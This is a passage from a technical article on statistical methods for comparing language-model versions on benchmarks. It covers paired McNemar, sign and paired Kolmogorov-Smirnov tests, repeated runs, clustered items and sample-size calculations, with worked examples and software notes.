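The unpaired conditional test gives a p-value of about 0.30 for the same pass rates, and a KS test that ignores both the pairing and the ties gives 0.91. The gap is 8 percentage points in each calculation, but its standard deviation under the null hypothesis is 6.8 points for independent samples and 3.5 points for these pairs.

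Computing the paired p-value requires the numbers of gains and losses, because the same two pass rates can give different p-values. Scores of 60 and 68 could also arise from eight gains and no losses, with a p-value of 0.008, or from 40 gains and 32 losses, with a p-value of 0.41.

The sign test extends the calculation to rubric grades and continuous metrics. It counts the items whose scores rose and those whose scores fell, ignores ties, and compares the counts with tosses of a fair coin. For pass/fail marks it is identical to the exact McNemar test. Regardless of the benchmark's size, neither test can reach the 5% level unless at least six scores change, because even five changes in the same direction give a two-sided p-value of $2/32 = 0.0625$.

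McNemar's original version replaces the coin-toss calculation with a large-sample approximation. It computes

$$\frac{(\text{gains} - \text{losses})^2}{\text{gains} + \text{losses}}$$

and compares the result with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. For ten gains and two losses the statistic is 5.33 and the p-value is 0.021, little more than half the exact value. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses this form to compare prompts on the same 164 programming problems. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) uses the exact test and illustrates it with 20 problems, of which a new method fixes eight and breaks one. The p-value is $20/512$, which happens to be 0.039 again. The exact calculation is so easy that there is little reason to use the approximation when few items change.

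### Changed answers in a model that has not got worse

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) apply McNemar's test to models modified to run faster or more cheaply, for example by quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits. Even a mathematically lossless change can alter some answers, because computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions.

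Counting the changed answers is therefore not enough. Dutta and others earlier proposed measuring degradation by the share of items whose mark flips from pass to fail or from fail to pass. Kübler and colleagues object that marks also flip when the model hasn't been modified. If losses and gains balance, even a thousand flips are no evidence of a decline in accuracy. Their test checks for an excess of losses over gains, and it is one-sided because they only want to detect declines. An evaluator looking only for an improvement in the 100-item example would likewise use the one-sided p-value, $79/4096 = 0.019$.

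In one of their experiments, on a quantized version of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, accuracy fell by 0.79% over several datasets. Treating the two accuracies as independent made the drop hard to distinguish from noise, while the paired test gave a p-value of 0.000017. For typical modified models, with accuracy near 50% and a flip rate near 10%, they calculate that ignoring the pairing overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2.

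Detecting a small decline still requires a lot of data. With a flip rate of 10%, a fall of 0.3 percentage points is significant at the one-sided 5% level only with about 30,000 items. Items that don't flip contribute nothing to the test, so Kübler and colleagues recommend removing those that are unlikely to flip. They cut MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice benchmark, by almost half while keeping most of the items that flipped. This saves computing time, but accuracy on the remaining items can't be compared with published scores.

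Flips also come from the random sampling of answers. Wang found that, in paired comparisons, this noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of items, so running each item several times can help.

### The paired KS test

Swapping labels within items works for any statistic, including $D$. The paired KS test recomputes $D$ for every combination of swaps, where each item's two scores are either exchanged or kept. The p-value is the share of combinations that give a $D$ at least as large as the observed one.

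This test is exact under the item-by-item null, which says that both versions have the same probability $f_i(a)$ of scoring $a$ on item $i$. If the versions answer independently, the old version scores $a$ and the new one scores $b$ with probability $f_i(a)f_i(b)$, and the reverse is equally likely. Given the two scores on an item, each was therefore equally likely to belong to either version. Answers to different items are also independent, so all $2^n$ combinations of swaps are equally likely. The observed $D$ is thus a random draw from the $2^n$ values, so its p-value is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time.

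The test allows ties and any variation in difficulty between items, and it does not require the items to be a random sample from any population. With pass/fail marks, $D$ is the difference between the number of gains and the number of losses, divided by $n$, and the paired KS test is the exact McNemar test.

### When the two scores are not interchangeable

Independent answers are sufficient for the proof but not necessary. What the test needs is that each pair of scores is exchangeable, so that for all $s$ and $t$

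$$P(A_i \le s,\ B_i \le t) = P(A_i \le t,\ B_i \le s),$$

and that this symmetry survives when the evaluator swaps some items and not others. Kuchibhotla (2020), in *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests*, shows that scores are exchangeable if each combines a shared random factor with its own independent noise, provided that all the scores do so in the same way. The difficulty of a randomly drawn item is such a factor. Kuchibhotla also notes that exchangeable scores must have identical distributions, but that identical distributions do not guarantee exchangeability.

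With three grades, the overall null can be true even when the paired scores are not exchangeable. Suppose an update turns every 0 into a 1, every 1 into a 2 and every 2 into a 0, and that a randomly drawn item is equally likely to have any of the three old grades. Each version then gets each grade a third of the time, so the overall null is true. But the old and new grades are (0, 1) a third of the time and never (1, 0), so the scores are not exchangeable. With pass/fail marks, equal pass rates make gains and losses equally probable, so the scores are exchangeable. For randomly drawn items, the exact McNemar test is therefore also a test of the overall null.

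With more than two grades, the swap test is no longer exact for the overall null, but it becomes accurate as the number of items grows. Bugni and colleagues proved this for a version of the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which adds up squared gaps. They say their analysis extends in principle to the KS statistic when the evaluator measures the gaps at a finite set of points, which a rubric already has. The result holds because a swap reverses the sign of an item's contribution to the gap at every threshold but not its size. Averaged over random swaps, the contributions have the same variances and covariances as they do in repeated sampling under the overall null.

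But Bugni and colleagues also found that with three or more measurements per unit, shuffling them can give the wrong false-positive rate even in large samples, unless the statistic is standardized by its estimated covariances. If an evaluator compares three versions at once by shuffling the labels within each item, the test of the overall null may not be valid without this standardization.

If the evaluator treats the items as fixed, the swap test is conservative for the overall null in large samples. For example, two versions with fully repeatable answers might differ on ten items, with five gains and five losses. Their pass rates agree on every run, so $D$ is always zero and the test never rejects. The swaps still create variation because they treat each of the ten differences as if it could have gone either way.

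Swapping scores within items does not protect against a shift that affects a whole run, such as stricter judging of the new version, because the test treats score drops on different items as independent chance events. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a useful safeguard that compares two samples from the same model, where no true difference exists. If these comparisons often produce small p-values, something other than the version varies between runs.

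### Software for the paired KS test

Swapping equal scores has no effect, so only items whose scores differ between the two versions matter to the calculation. With 20 such items there are about a million combinations of swaps, which a computer can list. With 30 there are about a billion, so sampling swaps at random is more practical.

The R function in *Package 'ppks'* (Tsagris, 2025) takes two paired lists of scores and returns a p-value from random permutations, 999 by default. Tsagris credits the test to Wang, Amsler and Schmidt (2025, *A randomly swapped bootstrap for paired data*, *Empirical Economics*). With 999 permutations, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001 if the function also counts the observed assignment.

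Swapping within pairs is older than that paper. In 2005 an R user asked on a mailing list for a paired KS test, and Snow (2005), in *permutational Kolmogorov-Smirnov p-value for paired data*, replied with a few lines of code that swap each pair at random and recompute $D$ a thousand times. The code counts only simulated values strictly larger than the observed $D$, so anyone who copies it should also count those equal to it. In the example with ten gains and two losses, leaving them out would reduce the p-value from 0.039 to about 0.006.

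### Uniform small gains

The paired KS test can miss an improvement on every item. Suppose six items have these grades on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| New version | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

All six grades rise by one point. The sign test gives a two-sided p-value of $2/64 = 0.031$, the smallest possible with six items. But the KS statistic $D$ is only 1/3, and the paired KS test gives a p-value of 0.75.

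The reason is that the gap at each threshold depends only on items whose two grades fall on either side of it. An item that rises from grade 2 to grade 3 changes only the share of grades at or below 2. The gap after grade 2 therefore depends only on items 2 and 3, and the gap after grade 4 only on items 5 and 6. Items 1 and 4 are each alone at their thresholds, so the gap there cannot exceed 1/6. After random swaps, $D$ is at least 1/3 if items 2 and 3 move in the same direction or if items 5 and 6 do. Each event has probability 1/2, so the chance that neither happens is 1/4 and the p-value is 3/4.

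$D$ is the largest gap at any single threshold, so it doesn't combine evidence from different parts of the scale. The sign test counts all six improvements together and gives a p-value of 0.031. Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, which also accounts for the size of each change, gives the same p-value here.

A somewhat larger benchmark doesn't solve the problem. If 24 items have six old grades at each level from 1 to 4, and every grade rises by one point, the sign test's p-value is about one in eight million. The paired KS test's p-value is $1-(31/32)^4 = 0.12$, the probability that all six items at one or more levels would move in the same direction by chance. With 32 items, eight at each level, the KS p-value falls to 0.03.

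The comparison reverses if the update makes the scores more extreme. Suppose the old version gets a 3 on each of 20 items, while the new version gets a 2 on ten of them and a 4 on the other ten. With ten rises and ten falls, the sign test gives a p-value of 1. In the paired KS test, the gap is one half after grade 2 and again after grade 3. Random swaps produce a gap that large only if the ten items that fell, or the ten that rose, are all swapped or all left unswapped, so the p-value is 0.004.

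Another option is to apply a KS statistic to the differences between the paired scores. *Differentially Private Kolmogorov-Smirnov-Type Tests* (2022) describes a test that takes the difference on each item and compares the empirical distribution function of these differences with that of their negatives. If old and new scores are exchangeable, the differences are symmetric about zero, and the two functions should be close. The examples have these p-values when all three tests use exact swaps:

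| Change | Sign test | Paired KS test | KS test on the differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 items, all up one grade | 0.031 | 0.75 | 0.031 |
| 20 items, ten up and ten down from grade 3 | 1 | 0.004 | 1 |

The test on the differences detects the uniform improvement because all six differences are +1 and their negatives are all −1. It cannot detect the second change because ten differences of +1 and ten of −1 are symmetric around zero. For most model updates, the first concern is whether answers got better or worse, so the sign test or another test of the differences is the safer main analysis. The paired KS test is worth adding when a change in the spread of the scores would matter.

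### How many shared items a comparison needs

Kotawala examined how often public benchmarks are large enough to detect the gaps leaderboards show. The main dataset has pass/fail marks for five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, which gives ten model pairs per benchmark and 40 comparisons in total.

For each pair, Kotawala calculates how many items an evaluator would need to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power at the 5% level. If $\delta$ is the gap and $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of the difference between the two marks on an item, the required number is

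$$N^* = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2}.$$

For pass/fail marks, $\sigma_D^2$ is the share of items whose marks differ, minus $\delta^2$. In the example with ten gains and two losses, the formula gives about 140 items. Independent samples with the same pass rates would need about 560 items per version. The reduction was smaller but still large in Kotawala's 40 comparisons, where the unpaired formula gave 2.15 times as many items at the median.

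Eleven of the 40 comparisons had fewer items than required: all seven with gaps of up to 2 percentage points and four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points. Every comparison with a gap above 5 points had enough items. After a Bonferroni correction for 40 tests, which roughly doubles the required number of items, 14 comparisons had too few.

One of the eleven is borderline. On HellaSwag, which tests common-sense sentence completion, gemma-7b beat Llama-3-8B by 0.46 percentage points over 10,042 items. Gemma-7b alone was right on 295 items, and Llama-3-8B alone on 249. The chi-square approximation gives a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gives 0.054, so whether the difference is significant at the 5% level depends on the test, even though the two p-values are nearly the same. The required number of items is 20,255, about twice as many as the benchmark has.

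Kotawala's criterion is stricter than significance at the 5% level, so a significant comparison can still fail it. A gap that just reaches the 5% level is 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were that size, a new experiment would be significant only about half the time. Meeting the 80% target requires a gap of 2.80 standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. For a single pair, as Kotawala acknowledges, the criterion therefore adds nothing to the p-value. The formula is more useful before the evaluation, when the evaluator can enter the smallest change that would matter. Detecting a one-point change requires about 9,400 items if 12% of marks differ between versions, but only about 1,600 if 2% do.

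Estimates of how many items a comparison needs can also be very unstable when they are based on an observed gap. On the benchmark Winogrande, one model alone was correct on 121 items and the other alone on 120, and detecting a gap that small would take an estimated 2.4 million items. Kotawala advises reading this number as "far beyond resolution" and not as a target sample size.

The number of items a paired test needs depends heavily on how similar the two models are, as comparisons among the ten leading models on a later MMLU-Pro leaderboard show. Calme-3.2-78b and its predecessor, calme-3.1-78b, were 1.18 points apart and were marked differently on only 364 of 12,032 items, so 1,697 items would have been enough to detect the gap. Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz were further apart, at 1.88 points, but their marks differed on 3,134 items, and detecting the gap would have taken 5,787. Successive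 versions of one model tend to agree on most items, so paired tests should be especially helpful for judging updates.

Four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models on that leaderboard fell short of the target. The number rose to six when Kotawala allowed for the grouping of items into 14 subjects. For one pair, with a gap of 6.6 points, the number of items required rose from 433 to 13,621 because the difference was concentrated in particular subjects. This correction is appropriate for claims about subjects outside the benchmark, but it is unnecessary for testing the item-by-item null on the existing items, since the proof for within-item swaps holds for any mixture of subjects.

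### What evaluation toolkits provide

Widely used toolkits save the data a paired test needs, but they do not always run the test. According to Kübler and colleagues, the LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source program for running benchmarks, reports a standard error for each task separately and can save the score on each item. A user who combines the two standard errors as if the samples were independent will overstate the uncertainty of the difference. Kübler and colleagues published a script that reads the item-level scores and runs their version of McNemar's test.

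The inspect_evals repository is a collection of more than 70 evaluations created with the UK AI Security Institute. Its maintainers' paper, *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025), gives the unpaired standard error as $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$ and the paired one as the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences divided by $\sqrt{n}$. In the example with pass rates of 60% and 68%, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement is −5 to 21 percentage points with the unpaired formula and 1 to 15 points with the paired one. Both methods concern the mean difference, so neither would detect a change that spreads the scores out without changing their mean.

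Kotawala's package, llm-power, calculates required sample sizes for paired marks. It also avoids a mistake that is easy to make with a calculator for independent samples, which is to include the variance of only one version. For pass rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the correct unpaired requirement is 1,471 items per version. Multiplying that by $1-0.3$ to adjust for pairing gives 1,030, close to the paired answer of 1,028. With the variance of only one version, the formula gives 736 items, and the same adjustment reduces this to 515, about half the number needed.

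The standard KS functions, R's `ks.test` and SciPy's `ks_2samp`, have no paired option and treat the two lists of scores as independent samples. R users can use ppks for a paired test. In Python, SciPy's `permutation_test` swaps scores within items if the user supplies $D$ as the statistic and sets `permutation_type='samples'`. The default, `'independent'`, reassigns the labels across the whole pool and so ignores the pairing.

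## Repeated runs of the same items

Evaluators often run a benchmark several times to average out the randomness in a model's answers. With $n$ items and $R$ runs, each version has $nR$ scores, and the easiest analysis is to pool each version's scores and pass the two lists to `ks.test` or `ks_2samp`. The resulting $D$ is a sensible summary, because the pooled empirical distribution function at $t$ is the share of runs scoring at most $t$ on each item, averaged over items. But the p-value is unreliable, because both functions assume i.i.d. scores, and repeated answers to the same items are not i.i.d.

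If the update changed nothing on any item, the pooled p-value is usually too large. If the two versions differ on particular items but have the same overall score distribution, the pooled p-value can be far too small, and extra runs make this error worse.

### The variance of the gap

Let $p_{Ai}(t)$ be the chance that version A scores at most $t$ on item $i$, define $p_{Bi}(t)$ in the same way for version B, and suppose that all runs are independent given the item. The share of version A's runs on item $i$ that score at most $t$ then has mean $p_{Ai}$ and variance $p_{Ai}(1-p_{Ai})/R$. For a fixed set of items, the gap $\hat F_A - \hat F_B$ at $t$ therefore has mean $\frac1n\sum(p_{Ai}-p_{Bi})$ and variance

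$$\frac{1}{n^2R}\sum_{i}\bigl[p_{Ai}(1-p_{Ai})+p_{Bi}(1-p_{Bi})\bigr].$$

If the items are a random sample, the mean gap also varies from one sample of items to the next, with variance $\frac1n\operatorname{Var}_i(p_{Ai}-p_{Bi})$. Adding the two sources gives

$$\operatorname{Var}[\hat F_A-\hat F_B]=\frac1n\operatorname{Var}_i(p_{Ai}-p_{Bi})+\frac{1}{nR}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[p_{Ai}(1-p_{Ai})+p_{Bi}(1-p_{Bi})\bigr].$$

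These are the item term and the run term. Adding runs reduces only the run term. A pooled test does not account for this structure and uses a variance of $2F(1-F)/(nR)$, where $F$ is the common overall distribution function.

Under the item-by-item null, $p_{Ai}=p_{Bi}$ on every item, so the item term is zero. The average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ equals $F(1-F)$ minus the variance of $p_i$ across items. If items differ in difficulty, the pooled test is therefore conservative for any number of runs, just as the unpaired test is for a single run.

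Under the overall null, only the averages of $p_{Ai}$ and $p_{Bi}$ have to agree, so the item term can remain. Let $\rho$ be the variance of $p_i$ across items divided by $F(1-F)$, known as the intraclass correlation, and suppose it is the same for both versions. Let $c$ be the correlation across items between $p_{Ai}$ and $p_{Bi}$. The ratio of the true variance to the assumed one is

$$1-\rho+R\rho(1-c),$$

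which exceeds 1 when $R(1-c)$ does. With ten runs, the pooled test is anti-conservative as soon as the correlation falls below 0.9. For large benchmarks with $\rho=0.75$, a pooled test of pass/fail marks at the 5% level has these false-positive rates:

| Runs | $c=1$ (item-by-item null) | $c=0.9$ | $c=0.5$ | $c=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.06% | 1.3% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 1.3% | 18% | 33% |
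| 10 | 0.01% | 5% | 33% | 48% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 48% | 75% | 82% |

An intraclass correlation of 0.75 is realistic. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) estimated values from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74, for models that attempted 99 programming problems five times each.

### Fifty items, ten runs

Suppose a benchmark has 50 pass/fail items, and each version gets the same result every time it runs a given item. For each item, a coin toss decides whether version A always passes or always fails, and a separate toss decides for version B. The overall null hypothesis is true because both versions pass half of all such items.

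The run term is zero. The difference $p_{Ai}-p_{Bi}$ is 1 with probability 1/4, −1 with probability 1/4, and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 1/2. The item term is therefore $0.5/50 = 0.01$, and the gap in pass rates has a standard deviation of 0.1. After ten runs, the pooled test uses 500 marks per version and an assumed standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5/500}=0.032$. Its cut-off at the 5% level is a gap of about 6.2 percentage points, less than two-thirds of the true standard deviation.

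Exactly 48% of gaps fall beyond that cut-off, compared with 54% under a normal approximation, because the gap moves in steps of 2 points and a 6-point gap is just short of the cut-off. Even the no-ties p-value from `ks_2samp`, which is normally very conservative for pass/fail marks, falls below 0.05 in 37% of such comparisons. With 100 runs, the pooled conditional test would reject whenever the two versions passed different numbers of items, which would happen 92% of the time.

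These rejections are correct if the claim is about the 50 items themselves, since a version that always passes 28 of them does better on that list than one that always passes 24. But neither version is better on the wider population of items, so the rejections are false positives for a claim about that population. The item-by-item null is false in both cases, and the pooled test detects this only when the gains and losses happen not to balance.

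Zhou and colleagues found that, for the median model, the pooled 95% interval for the pass rate was about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about the 99 problems tested. In their simulations, the pooled interval contained the population pass rate only 60–72% of the time. When they resampled whole problems instead, they could not distinguish the models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard.

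Climate researchers have the same problem with daily temperatures, since warm days tend to follow warm days. Lanzante (2021), in *Testing for differences between two distributions in the presence of serial correlation*, found that the ordinary two-sample KS test had false positive rates of roughly 30–50% when successive values were strongly correlated.

### Items that trade places

Real updates improve performance on some items and worsen it on others. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) compared two pairs of models on 2,000 MMLU-Pro items from physics, law, psychology and economics, with ten sampled answers per item. Llama 3.1 8B scored 38.6%, up 1.6 points from Llama 3 8B. Qwen3-8B scored 47.7%, up 2.8 points from Qwen2.5-7B.

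To judge individual items, Cacioli adapted the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has improved by more than measurement error. The index divides the change in an item's pass rate by a standard error, and Cacioli counts the item as reliably changed if the result is beyond ±1.96. For Llama, 21% of the items reliably changed, and for Qwen, 28% did. Of the 560 changed Qwen items, 306 improved and 254 got worse. Declines outnumbered improvements in law for Qwen and in physics for Llama, so the overall gain would mislead someone who needs the model for those subjects.

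These percentages are rough. Cacioli uses one standard error for all the items in a pair, and it is so small that a change of two answers in ten counts as reliable. An item whose chance of passing stayed at 50% would show a change that large about half the time by luck. The Llama counts are also inconsistent, because 21% of 2,000 is about 426 items, but the reported 321 improvements and 270 declines add up to 591.

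Chance alone can't explain the overall movement, however. Cacioli excluded items on which both versions were at the floor or ceiling, and found a mean absolute change of 0.31 on the remaining 952 Llama items and 0.67 on the 652 Qwen items. With ten runs per version, sampling noise alone produces a mean absolute change of at most about 0.18, which occurs when every item has a 50% chance of passing.

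The Qwen figures also show how much pooling can exaggerate the evidence. If all 20,000 marks per version were independent, the standard error of the 2.8-point gain would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.449\times0.551+0.477\times0.523}{20{,}000}}=0.0050,$$

and $z$, the gain divided by its standard error, would be 5.6. If the items are the independent units, the standard error depends on the variance of $d_i$, the change in pass rate on item $i$. The mean of the squares is never less than the square of the mean, so the average of $d_i^2$ over all 2,000 items is at least $\frac{652}{2000}\times0.67^2=0.146$. Subtracting $0.028^2$ and dividing by 2,000 gives a standard error of at least 0.0085, so $z$ is at most about 3.3. The two-sided p-value rises from about two in a hundred million to at least 0.001.

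The gain is still significant, but the pooled calculation understated the standard error by a factor of at least 1.7. With an understatement that large, a pooled test at the 5% level rejects a true overall null hypothesis about 25% of the time.

If the claim is only about these 2,000 items, the evidence is much stronger than the pooled calculation shows. Cacioli's intraclass correlations of 0.894 and 0.958 imply that randomness in the answers contributes a standard error of only about 0.0014, which puts the gain about 21 standard errors from zero.

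### Data noise and prediction noise

Wang calls the two sources of variance data noise, from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, from the model's varying answers. They correspond to the item term and the run term for a single run. Prediction noise usually dominates paired comparisons. In Wang's example from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models each solve about half the problems. An unpaired comparison of single runs needs a gap of 11 points to reach the 5% level, and a paired comparison needs 8. Pairing with enough runs to average away most of the prediction noise reduces the required gap to 2 to 4 points.

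Repeated runs can help more in comparing two versions than in scoring one model. Zhou and colleagues calculate that unlimited repetition would narrow their median model's confidence interval by only 14%, but this figure is for one model's score, where most of the variance comes from differences in difficulty between items. When the same items are hard for both versions, most of that variance cancels out of the difference between their scores. With $\rho=0.75$, the variance between items in one version's score is three times the variance between runs. In the difference between two versions with $c=0.9$ and one run per item, however, the variance from runs is more than three times the variance from items.

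Temperature can also change the balance between data noise and prediction noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that data noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, although the total noise hardly changed. Zhou and colleagues mostly used a temperature of 0.3.

The Qwen comparison is an exception to Wang's usual pattern. After ten runs, prediction noise makes up less than 3% of the variance of the item-level differences. Further runs would barely change $z$, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from which items the benchmark contains.

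To estimate the split, an evaluator needs at least two runs and a correction. The observed differences $\hat d_i$ vary across items partly because each pass rate comes from only $R$ answers, so the evaluator has to subtract the leftover prediction noise:

$$\operatorname{Var}_i(p_{Ai}-p_{Bi})\approx \operatorname{Var}_i(\hat d_i)-\frac1R\,\operatorname{mean}_i(w_{Ai}+w_{Bi}),\qquad w=\frac{R}{R-1}\,\hat p(1-\hat p).$$

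Without this correction, two identical models would appear to have data noise. Wang found that five runs without the correction gave a relative error of about 70% on MATH500, a set of math problems, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

Some evaluators instead report the standard deviation of the run averages, which omits data noise and measures prediction noise imprecisely. In Wang's simulated example with 100 items and five runs, the variance estimate based on the five averages was about 500 times as variable as the one based on the item-level marks.

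### Procedures that respect the items

The simplest valid way to analyze the mean score is to average each item's runs, take the difference between versions on each item, and compute the standard error from those $n$ differences. Miller recommended item-level averages in 2024 and warned that a standard error pooled over all answers is inconsistent, meaning it doesn't approach the right value as the data grow.

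A KS test on the two lists of per-item averages is less useful. It does not detect items trading places. If half the items go from never passing to always passing and the other half do the reverse, the two sorted lists are identical. The test can also reject when the overall null is true. Suppose the old version passes every item half the time, while the new one always passes half the items and never passes the rest. The pooled marks have the same distribution, but the per-item averages cluster around 0.5 for the old version and are all 0 or 1 for the new one. A user who values consistency may care about that difference, but it is not a change in the score distribution. The test also needs the same number of runs per item for both versions, because averages of five answers are more spread out than averages of ten from the same model.

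It is better to keep the pooled $D$ but compute its null distribution in a way that accounts for runs being grouped by item. For each item, one method either swaps all of version A's runs with all of version B's or leaves both in place. Like the single-run paired test it extends, this method is exact under the item-by-item null and, with many randomly drawn items, accurate for the overall null. In the example with 50 items and ten identical runs, it gives the same p-value as the exact McNemar test on one run, so it rejects at most 5% of the time.

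Additional runs don't increase the number of possible block swaps, so with five items the test can't reach the 5% level even after a thousand runs.

A stratified permutation test instead shuffles the version labels among the $2R$ scores on each item separately. Under the item-by-item null, those scores are independent draws from one distribution, so all $\binom{2R}{R}$ assignments on an item are equally likely and the test is exact. It works even with very few items, since three items with five runs per version allow $252^3$ assignments, about 16 million, while block swaps allow only eight.

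This extra sensitivity comes from treating the items as fixed. In the 50-item example, permuting runs within items rejects the null hypothesis about 62% of the time. That rejection rate is appropriate for testing whether the versions perform the same on every item, which is false in this example, but not for testing a claim about the wider population of items.

Permuting runs can also detect changes that cancel out across items if the evaluator replaces $D$ with a statistic that ignores the direction of each change, such as the sum of $|\hat p_{Ai}-\hat p_{Bi}|$. Suppose one item goes from five passes in five runs to none, and another goes from none to five. The versions' overall pass rates are equal, so $D=0$. But only 4 of the $252^2=63{,}504$ assignments separate the versions completely on both items, so the p-value for the sum is 0.00006. Block swaps can't be used for this test because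 they never change the sum.

The same limitation affects Cacioli's check against chance, which used 1,000 "block-level permutations". The reported 95th percentiles for the number of improved items are 229 for Llama and 299 for Qwen. These are about what one would get by tossing a coin for each changed item, with 426 changed items for Llama and 560 for Qwen. The check therefore seems to test whether improvements outnumber declines, not whether more items changed than noise would produce. Qwen passes narrowly, with 306 improvements against a threshold of 299. If Llama's total is 426, it fails, because the published 11.0% of 2,000 items is only 220 improvements, below the threshold of 229. Permuting the runs within items would test the number of changed items directly.

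Run permutation requires independent runs. If a provider caches answers, ten requests may return the same answer ten times, and the test would count one lucky pass as ten independent passes. Block swaps remain valid if caching works the same way for both versions.

A bootstrap accounts directly for the randomness of the items. It draws $n$ items with replacement, keeps both versions' runs on each, and recomputes the gap at every threshold. For a p-value, the evaluator subtracts the observed gaps from the resampled ones and counts how often the largest remaining gap is at least $D$. This tests the overall null for the wider population. Zhou and colleagues also resampled the runs within each chosen problem, which counts some of the run noise twice. The extra step had a small effect. Their 95% intervals for a single model's pass rate contained the true value in 94.9–95.6% of simulations with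 it and 93.5–94.8% without it.

If the claim is only about average performance on the existing items, the evaluator can keep the items fixed and resample the runs, or use the run term as the variance. The procedures compare as follows when the runs are independent and equal in number:

| Procedure | Item-by-item null | Overall null, existing items | Overall null, wider population |
|---|---|---|---|
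| Pool all scores | conservative | conservative | can be badly anti-conservative |
| Swap whole item blocks | exact | conservative | accurate with many items |
| Permute runs within items | exact | conservative with many items | can be badly anti-conservative |
| Resample items | accurate with many items | conservative | accurate with many items |
| Resample runs within items | approximate | approximate | can be badly anti-conservative |

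For a model update, block swaps are a good default when there are dozens of items or more. Permuting runs is better when the evaluator has a handful of important tasks and wants to know whether anything changed on them.

### Items that come in groups

Items can share a source just as runs share an item. In 2024 Miller brought clustered standard errors, a standard tool in the social sciences, to language-model evaluation. If $d_i$ is the difference between two versions on item $i$ and $\bar d$ is its average, the clustered standard error is

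$$\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Bigr)^2},$$

where $c$ now runs over the clusters. If differences within a cluster are unrelated, this gives about the same answer as the ordinary formula. If they are identical, each cluster counts as a single observation. For single-model scores, Miller found that clustering increased the standard error by a factor of 1.9 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, but only 1.1 on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage.

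For a claim about new passages, the permutation test likewise swaps all the items from a passage together. Swapping items one at a time is still exact for the item-by-item null if the answers are independent, but not if the model answers all the questions about a passage in one conversation, because an early mistake can then affect later answers.

When the two versions have answered different passages, there are no paired results to swap, so the evaluator should reassign whole passages between the versions. Fisheries scientists do this with the KS statistic because fish caught in the same haul are not independent samples. The `clus.lf` function, described in R Documentation's *Statistical Comparison of Length Frequencies from Simple Random Cluster Sampling*, randomly reassigns whole hauls to the two groups and recomputes $D$. By default it does this only 100 times, which is too few for a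 precise p-value.

Evaluators can easily overlook groups of items that share a source. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for language models that act as judges, takes its 250 relevance items from 50 topics and its 250 factuality items from 125 source records. Resampling the sources instead of the items left its conclusions unchanged. But for two of its tasks, a script had not used the field that records each item's source and had printed item-level intervals under the label "source-clustered".

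### An independence assumption in a trust audit

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, examined whether scores on tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety carry over from one model generation to the next. They tested three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models on five benchmarks, using the same 200 items per benchmark and three prompt templates. Scores rose or fell by an average of 8.00 percentage points between adjacent generations.

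For comparison, they simulated scores with no real change between generations, drawing the number of correct answers for each generation and template independently using a common pass rate. The average simulated change was 2.22 points. This simulation treated three templates on 200 items as 600 independent marks per generation, as a pooled test of repeated runs does.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation could overstate or understate how much real differences vary, because reusing the items across generations reduces that variation and the correlation between templates increases it. They therefore report the ratio of 3.6 between the observed and simulated changes as an effect size, not a p-value. They saved only totals, so nobody can rerun the analysis with items as the units.

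We can still bound the error from the templates. At worst, all three templates give the same result on every item, which leaves 200 independent marks instead of 600 and multiplies the simulated change by $\sqrt3$, to about 3.8 points. Unless the generations tend to succeed on opposite items, the observed 8.00 points is therefore at least twice what chance would produce, even for a claim about new items of the same kind.

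## Power and the choice of test statistic

Reassigning the version labels gives an exact p-value for any statistic, including the plain difference in means, so exactness is no reason to prefer the KS test. The choice of statistic determines which changes the test is likely to detect.

### What the KS test gives up

Given enough independent scores, the KS test will detect any difference between two score distributions, but it needs a large gap between the empirical distribution functions to reach significance. For two samples of $n$ untied scores each, the critical gap at the 5% level is about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 0.19 with 100 scores per version and 0.06 with 1,000.

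This threshold is the same all along the scale, but chance produces much smaller gaps near the ends than in the middle. If a share $t$ of the scores lies at or below some point, the gap there has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{t(1-t)}\sqrt{2/n}$ under the null hypothesis. A significant gap must therefore be at least 2.7 standard deviations from zero at the median, 4.5 at the 10th percentile, 6.2 at the 5th and 13.6 at the 1st. *Goodness of fit tests in terms of local levels* (2016) describes the same pattern in the one-sample test. In large samples, a one-sided KS test at the 5% level is as strict at the median as a separate test there at about the 0.7% level, and it becomes stricter towards the ends.

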